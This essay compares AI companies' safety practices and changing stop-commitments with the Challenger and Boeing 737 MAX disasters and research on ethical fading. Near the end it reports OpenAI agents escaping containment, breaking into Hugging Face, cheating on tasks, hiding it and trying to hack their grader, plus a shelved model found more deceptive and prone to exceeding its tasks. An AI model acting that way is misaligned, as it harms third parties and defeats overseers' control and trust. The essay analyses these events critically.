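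Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but thinks she sometimes assumes what she needs to prove. Showing that managers followed the rules doesn't show that they acted in good faith, since people can also use rules as cover. He adds that she had little access to events inside Thiokol, where people may have been more worried about the O-rings than the records show. Boisjoly had a different objection to her account, telling Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

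These objections leave room for more individual blame than Vaughan allows, but two other pieces of evidence support her view of how such disasters happen. In 2003, despite 17 years of warnings about Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam struck its wing. NASA had accepted foam damage on earlier flights much as it had accepted eroded rings. Vaughan accepts that cold calculation does occur, but she cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies in which only 2 showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

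### How a penalty can hide a moral question

The engineers at NASA were still trying to work out whether the shuttle was safe. People can also stop seeing a choice as a moral one at all. They then decide on other grounds, such as cost, without feeling that they have done wrong. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study how people make decisions in business, call this ethical fading.

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies that tested part of this idea. Volunteers played managers in a polluting industry whose companies had agreed to run costly equipment to clean their emissions. Each could save money by cheating while the others kept the agreement. Some faced no penalty for cheating, while others faced a weak one, a small fine with little chance of an inspection. In the first two studies, people cooperated less under the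 weak penalty than under none. The second study suggested that this was because the penalty led more people to see the choice as a business decision and fewer to see it as an ethical one.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that cleaning the emissions costs $100,000 and a company that cheats has a 5 percent chance of paying a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so a manager who sees only a business decision will cheat and save $90,000 on average. Without a fine, the same manager is more likely to ask whether it is right to break a promise and poison the air. The third study supported this account, finding that the size of the penalty mattered mainly to people who saw the decision as a business one. A large enough fine could therefore still deter cheating.

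These were role-playing exercises, but a field experiment published in 2000 had a similar result. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

Weak penalties might do harm if AI companies treat them as a price for breaking the rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a company like it could easily pay. But the law also makes companies publish their safety rules, and breaking one would do some damage to their reputation. Nobody has tested whether that deters violations more than a small fine encourages them.

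A safety threshold could also make it easier for staff deciding on a release to ask only whether the model's score is below the threshold. Without one, they would have to consider whether releasing the model is right. This is a guess based on the research on fines, which didn't involve thresholds.

### Excusing what one still recognises as harm

A person may also recognise a moral question and still find a way to justify what they do. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that most people behave well partly because they would condemn themselves for behaving badly. He used the term moral disengagement for switching off this self-criticism, and listed eight ways people do it. Three are especially relevant to companies: people compare what they do with something worse, attribute it to orders or circumstances, and describe it in softer words.

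In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, volunteers chose how strong an electric shock to give people who had performed badly at a task, though nobody actually received one. They chose stronger shocks when they believed the machine would deliver the average of several people's choices, so that no one person was responsible for the result. Thirty years later, Bandura helped to survey prison staff in three southern American states. Members of execution teams justified the death penalty more strongly, and accepted less personal responsibility for it, than guards who took no part in executions. The survey can't show whether taking part changed team members' views or people who already thought this way were more willing to join.

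AI leaders often give reasons that resemble two of the three on Bandura's list. Leaders who make the "safer hands" argument compare themselves favourably with others, and those who make the replacement argument attribute the outcome to circumstances. But an outsider can't use Bandura's list to tell a good reason from an excuse.

Vaughan's research suggests that strong words can lose their force too. Six months before the disaster, Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joints. At NASA, "catastrophe" was an official category for what would follow if a part failed, and over 700 parts of the shuttle had the same rating as the boosters, so the word may have alarmed managers less than an outsider would expect. According to Vaughan, managers and engineers who were really worried said they might have "a long day".

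### The Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's schedule came mainly from its promises to Congress, while Boeing's came from competition with the European manufacturer Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet that would burn much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. The following month Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, a 1960s design with new engines.

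The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. The first version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could set off the final version.

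A committee of the US House of Representatives described in a 2020 report how commercial promises affected the design. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the new one. This gave Boeing a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it persuaded the regulator to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

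A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew stop it. The airline then put the aircraft back into service. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

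The normalisation of deviance explains only part of what happened at Boeing. The company had no long series of harmless MCAS failures to get used to, and it made the most important decisions before any airline had flown the aircraft. Ethical fading fits the training decision better, because Boeing had attached a price to a question about what pilots needed to know. However, the record doesn't show how its staff saw the choice. The evidence of deception is also better than at NASA. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

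The two 737 MAX crashes also bear on Tan's prediction that a serious accident would not slow the AI race. The aircraft kept flying after the first crash, despite an official estimate of many more. After the second, regulators rather than Boeing grounded it, for 20 months in the United States. They had the power to ground every aircraft, but no authority has such power over every company's AI models.

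### Shorter tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had only one week to test for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities had been discovered only after two months.

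Some senior staff at OpenAI thought its priorities had changed. Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics site at the University of Texas, quotes both Leike and Microsoft, which described the pace of its own chatbot's release as "frantic".

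The fall in testing time from six months to one week resembles the O-ring case, because each release did no catastrophic harm and a slightly shorter test might have seemed reasonable the next time. But none of these reports describes anybody at OpenAI using the last safe release as an argument for testing the next model less. Competition explains the haste over GPT-4o at least as well, since OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. A shorter test can also be as good as a longer one. OpenAI said automation had made its testing faster, and a week is more reasonable for an update to a familiar model than for a new one. To show that OpenAI had become less careful, an outsider would need to know which dangers the shorter tests missed.

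Other companies' testing times are harder to find. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. A late report keeps outsiders from checking the company's testing until people are already using the model, though it doesn't show that the company tested too little.

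### Moving the line

Anthropic's handling of one of its thresholds is a closer parallel to Feynman's turbine blades. A model crosses the threshold if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic had set scores on automated tests, and it could easily rule out this ability in a model that fell below them. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said the model had roughly reached those scores. It still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying largely on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace such a researcher.

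This conclusion may have been right, because the tests covered short, tidy tasks, and a model can do well on them without being able to do a job that lasts for months. Feynman allowed that NASA, too, may have been right that an engine with a cracked blade could safely finish a flight. But both organisations moved to a less demanding standard of evidence after the results had reached the old limit. Anthropic's employees, unlike an automated test, also stood to lose from a finding that would slow the company down. Several companies have gone further and rewritten the thresholds or the safeguards attached to them.

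AI companies have placed the burden of proof sometimes on people who raise concerns and sometimes on people who say a model is safe. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, its expert testers, like Boisjoly, had a worry they couldn't quantify, and the company launched anyway. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe without them, as NASA normally did with launches. But Anthropic could still release the model with the safeguards, so its decision was a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a launch.

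### No worse than the others

Some companies judge a model partly by what rivals have already released. In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that other models already had might not count against it. OpenAI wrote two months later that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

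This is the replacement argument applied to a single model. The argument is fairly strong when the danger is instructions that anybody can already get elsewhere, but weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself, because each extra system is another that could escape control.

Companies that judge their risks by comparison with rivals can also keep accepting more risk indefinitely. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model up to 10 percent riskier than its rival's latest. After ten releases, the newest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the one they started from, though neither company ever took a large step. This is the normalisation of deviance across an industry. The companies don't need to make excuses to themselves, because each can truthfully say that it is close to the normal standard.

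### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA's engineers could recognise erosion in the shuttle's booster joints as a fault because they had designed the joints not to erode. AI developers have no such design for a model's behaviour. They train a model and then find out what it can do, so they often can't tell whether a strange result is a fault or normal for such models. This makes deviance harder to identify and perhaps easier to accept.

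AI companies also have no record of catastrophes comparable to the 121 failed rockets that NASA's safety officer could count. Trout argues that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. But smaller AI incidents are accumulating, and if companies come to treat break-ins by their AI agents as a routine part of testing, they will be acting much more like NASA did when it accepted eroded O-rings.

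The dispute about risk is different too. NASA's managers estimated the risk of failure to be about a thousand times lower than their engineers did, and the record of rocket failures gave Feynman a reason to side with the engineers. AI has no comparable record to settle the dispute, and some of the highest estimates of risk come from company leaders. Amodei already thinks AI might cause a catastrophe, so the filtering of bad news through layers of management can't explain why he keeps building it. That filtering could still keep him from hearing about a fault in a particular model, as it kept NASA's leaders from hearing about the waivers.

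Gradual habituation is a poor explanation for the decision to start an AI company. Several AI leaders said openly, before they had a product, that their technology might kill a great many people, and they still say so, whereas the people who approved Challenger's launch thought the shuttle would come back. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman remarked that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, as Ethics Unwrapped recalls. He may have been joking, but he had also written seriously about the danger. Habituation is a more plausible explanation for later, smaller decisions, such as accepting a week of testing where the company once took six months.

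## Written promises to stop, and how they were changed

A company that expects to get used to danger can write down in advance the point at which it will stop. Anthropic published such a promise in September 2023, when it had little revenue to lose, and withdrew the central part in February 2026.

### Tied to the mast

The head of an AI company might promise in advance to pause because he trusts his judgement now more than the judgement he will have later. Odysseus reasons the same way in the *Odyssey* when he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release, so that he can hear the Sirens without being lured to his death. While a dangerous model is still years away, the head of the company can decide calmly how much risk would justify stopping. Once it exists and a rival is close behind, he may find the evidence of danger less convincing than he would have earlier.

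A promise to stop may also persuade worried researchers to join the company. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convinces its rivals it will slow down can get them to slow down too.

A promise to stop works only if breaking it costs the company more than keeping it. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion in trust and goodwill by breaking its word. It will keep a promise to pause while a pause costs $100 million, but probably not once it has grown and a pause costs $5 billion. A promise backed only by reputation therefore weakens as the company's models improve and its sales grow, just as the danger is rising.

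Anthropic kept the power to change its written promise to stop, rather than giving that power to outsiders. The chief executive and the officer who oversees the policy containing the promise can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust that elects some of the company's directors.

Binding a company to a promise also has a drawback, because its leaders may later know something they didn't know when they made it. Much of the argument about Anthropic's promise is over whether the company learned something between 2023 and 2026 or gave in to a pressure it had foreseen.

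### The promise and its footnote

The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the company called the policy "a public commitment" and said it would not build or release models that could do catastrophic harm unless it had adequate protections in place.

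The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to act. The promise to pause now depended on what rivals did, but Anthropic put this in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

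Anthropic made smaller changes too. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, having finished the latest round three days late. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard, when a company is supposed to keep its promise despite such arguments.

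On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for a model that could do a junior researcher's work, but admitted that this conclusion relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

### The new rule

Anthropic published the rewritten policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. The company had been working on the rewrite for about a year, so the timing is probably a coincidence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic set out the measures it thought the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy had implied that Anthropic would protect its most capable models against theft by hostile governments. In the new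 policy, that protection became one of the recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's remaining promises to act alone were more modest. It would keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If it went ahead with a model largely because other companies' systems were already dangerous, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report.

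Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its co-founders, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member also preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

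### What the old promise did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He puts less weight on competition than the company does and more on what he calls design flaws. Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Karnofsky thinks the old promise worked when its goal was ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had committed to making it hard for people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons to "jailbreak" its models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without the policy. The next goals were out of reach. People generally understood the old policy to mean that more capable models would need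 protection against hackers working for governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to provide this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. RAND had concluded that its highest level of security, designed for such attackers, was "currently not possible".

An unreachable goal also put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. If it found that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would require it to stop, so the staff assessing the danger had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't. The promise was supposed to remove this kind of temptation. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach the convenient answer, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is better evidence than most of what he says, because it reflects badly on his employer.

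Karnofsky also notes that nine months after Anthropic put its precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence, despite a randomised trial, that the risk of helping amateurs make weapons was high. He expects to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company can't prove that its model is safe or persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone at that stage would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

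He adds that the industry doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma because some rivals would treat any pause as an opportunity. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same when a rival paused, so he presumably means that some companies wouldn't want a pause even if it bound everyone. If he is right, a promise to wait can't persuade them. But he doesn't name the companies, and outsiders can't check the claim.

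### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic did keep some conditional promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply to models it calls "highly capable", roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers three situations. The last row of the table shows the situation it leaves out.

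| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
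| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The omitted situation is the usual one in an AI race. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise in the second row. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its risks were contained, the chance that all four could do so would be 41 percent. Even if all four could, Anthropic would need strong evidence about models that they may be using only internally. It acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in.

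Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would lead to similar behaviour if every company knew what the others were doing. When none of them knows, the new rule makes Anthropic more likely to go ahead than the old one did.

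In a stag hunt, it can be sensible for a company to wait only if the others wait, but one of them has to wait first. If every company adopted the promise in the second row and none could yet show that its risks were contained, they could all race without breaking that promise. Evaluators working inside several companies might supply the missing evidence. Karnofsky writes of the appendix that "both the downsides and upsides of this content are pretty low".

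### What rivals' conduct changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI may relax the fixed requirements in its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, much as Anthropic could relax its own before 2026. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

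The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above that company's level. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's blocked 50 percent, OpenAI could in principle drop to 51 percent, provided it judged that people seeking dangerous help would simply go to the rival. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 clause may no longer be in force.

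Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It attached no conditions like OpenAI's, so it could lower a safeguard without announcing it and still be following its framework. If OpenAI did that, it would be violating its clause, and an outsider could catch the violation.

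All three companies therefore make at least some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic attracted more criticism than the others partly because it had promised more.

### November 2026

Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. By then it had changed the definition. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, the main test was whether AI capabilities were improving at twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI. In July the company added that the rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help.

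The addition matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former rate without AI, but AI's help kept it steady. That doubling could have met the April test, but it would fail the July test because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and not steady progress. This is a reasonable aim, though the company again narrowed a test as it came close to meeting it.

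In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had seen the unpublished version of that report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

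These figures support Karnofsky's complaint about the old system. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If reaching 2 had meant stopping for years, the company's future would have depended on a difference smaller than the error in the estimate, and its own staff would have made that estimate.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. He found no separate announcement on the company's news page, and notes that Anthropic has published too little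 of its forecasting for readers to judge the decision.

Under the new policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of projects. It plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security and systematic tests of how its models behave. By its own assessment, Anthropic completed one goal almost three months before the deadline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by 6 October the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks.

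The old policy might have had a much larger effect. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 took its threshold from the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, and Karnofsky believed that crossing that higher threshold would have required a pause. Anthropic could have either replied that no existing model had crossed it or used the exception in the footnote. But it would have had to do one of these in public, nine days before its shares began trading.

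*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's list of projects for the threshold includes no such step. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The pause shows that a company can stop releases without having promised to, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky, since it applied to releases and Anthropic could reverse it at will.

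### A bad promise or a broken one

Karnofsky's critics mostly accept that the old promise was unrealistic, but they object that Anthropic had benefited from it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone might have taken a job at Anthropic in 2024 because the company had promised to stop if it had to, then worked there for years before the promise changed.

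One commenter on Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had explained on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. The commenter recalled warning them that no company could protect its models from government hackers in time, so Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, and said that staff dismissed the warning. One person's memory of private conversations is limited evidence, but Karnofsky also says that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Yudkowsky, quoted in a post by Mowshowitz, said that he had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of that post asked where he had said so beforehand.

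Earlier in the year, the Center for AI Safety wrote in AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that AI companies were weakening their commitments as their profit incentives grew, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lacked robust commitments not to release systems they judged highly dangerous. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February rewrite. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

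People with such different views probably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatures doesn't show which criticism is right. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, since the centre had already written that the rivals lacked robust commitments too. The charge that Anthropic is racing towards something it warns about is fair as a description. Anthropic would answer that it does both because others will build the technology anyway. That answer depends on whether the replacement argument is sound.

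Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because they think a company should be honest about its limits. But they also expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. They argue that a report admitting to high risk would not alarm people the way a pause would have.

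Later events give some support to their preference for honesty. Once meeting the threshold no longer forced Anthropic to stop, the company announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold, before any model had clearly done so. Under the old rules it would have had good reason to wait. But the announcement was easier to make because it had so few consequences for the company, which also makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic will act on what it finds.

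Whether Anthropic learned something or gave in depends on which of its reasons one considers. It learned how hard it would be to keep government hackers out, and that evidence of danger could stay unclear for a long time. But it already knew about competition, since it had rivals in 2023 and in 2024 wrote an exception that applied if they were careless. A promise to pause is meant to hold when a rival is close, so one that lapses for that reason fails when it is most needed. Anthropic can say that the exception was there all along, but then its staff were wrong to describe the promise as binding.

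The company also had options between an open-ended pause and no promise. It could have promised to stop for a fixed period, say 60 days, after crossing a threshold, and to publish its evidence during that time. The government kept the company's two best models off the market for 19 days in June, and the company recovered. Karnofsky would probably object that nobody can foresee whether even a short pause will be useful, but a fixed period would at least limit the company's losses if the pause proved useless. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals in the roadmap.

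Any of these would still leave the company free to change its mind. Williams and Freund argue that if competition makes it impossible for one company to keep such promises alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for laws that bind everybody. Karnofsky recognized that regulators might conclude from the rewrite that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he agreed with that conclusion.

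## When leaders slowed down or asked to be slowed

In February 2026, Karnofsky doubted that any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, held back a new model and postponed its stock-market listing. In September, the heads of four competing companies called for a slower pace, all within nine hours. They gave up almost nothing by making these calls, while OpenAI lost time and money through some of its actions.

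### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. According to Amodei, they also attacked targets unrelated to those tasks and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

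Amodei cites the attack and AI's growing role in its own development as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that, to score well, agents will sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence for his timetable, which depends on how fast their abilities grow.

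### What OpenAI gave up

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) links the Hugging Face attack to a pause in parts of the company's model development.

The August pause probably did OpenAI little harm. It was partial, and on 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which brought major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Two weeks before the release, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But no formal agreement stopped AI companies from getting ahead of each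 other, and OpenAI's release ended the lull.

The second pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for the training it pauses, eleven idle days would waste about $300 million. The lost time might matter more, since a company with a three-month lead would lose about an eighth of it. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, and it needed some of those days to repair its containment anyway. When it resumed frontier training, it did so without live internet access.

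On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it was without a new flagship for perhaps a month or two.

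This is better evidence of caution than either pause, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and held it back because of its own tests. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. However, business customers would also object to a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. The case doesn't show that it would hold back a model that customers would love but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

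Altman's decision to postpone the listing involved the most money. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Two months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public. OpenAI has computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion, so it could have used a similar sum. But it can still list later and raise money privately in the meantime, so it bears the cost of a delay rather than losing the whole sum. Staying private also spares it from publishing accounts and risk warnings as detailed as Anthropic's.

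The timing of each company's decisions makes it hard to rank Anthropic and OpenAI by sincerity. Amodei called for a slower industry and took Anthropic public ten weeks later. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing for safety reasons nine days after releasing a much more capable model.

### Nine hours on 12 September

The calls for a slowdown followed a week of alarm inside the companies. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

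Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz gives the order of the replies:

- About 11 a.m.: Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right."
- 12:30 p.m.: Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 p.m.: Hassabis called the essay's direction correct and said that "the details need working through".

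None of these replies committed its author to anything. They could still have been useful as assurances in a stag hunt, though the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such assurances may be worthless even there. A leader who secretly plans to race also gains by persuading his rivals to wait, so he would send the same message as a sincere leader. In the two-company example at a 20 percent risk, where building is free and losing to a rival is worth −1, a company that builds can expect −1.0 if its rival waits and −1.8 if its rival builds too.

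The leaders also had reason to expect the government to refuse, which made asking for limits even less of a risk to their businesses. Four days earlier, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* quotes Trump's answer to the calls: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Three steps, then five principles

By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His September plan has three steps:

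1. Each frontier AI company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a permanent place inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
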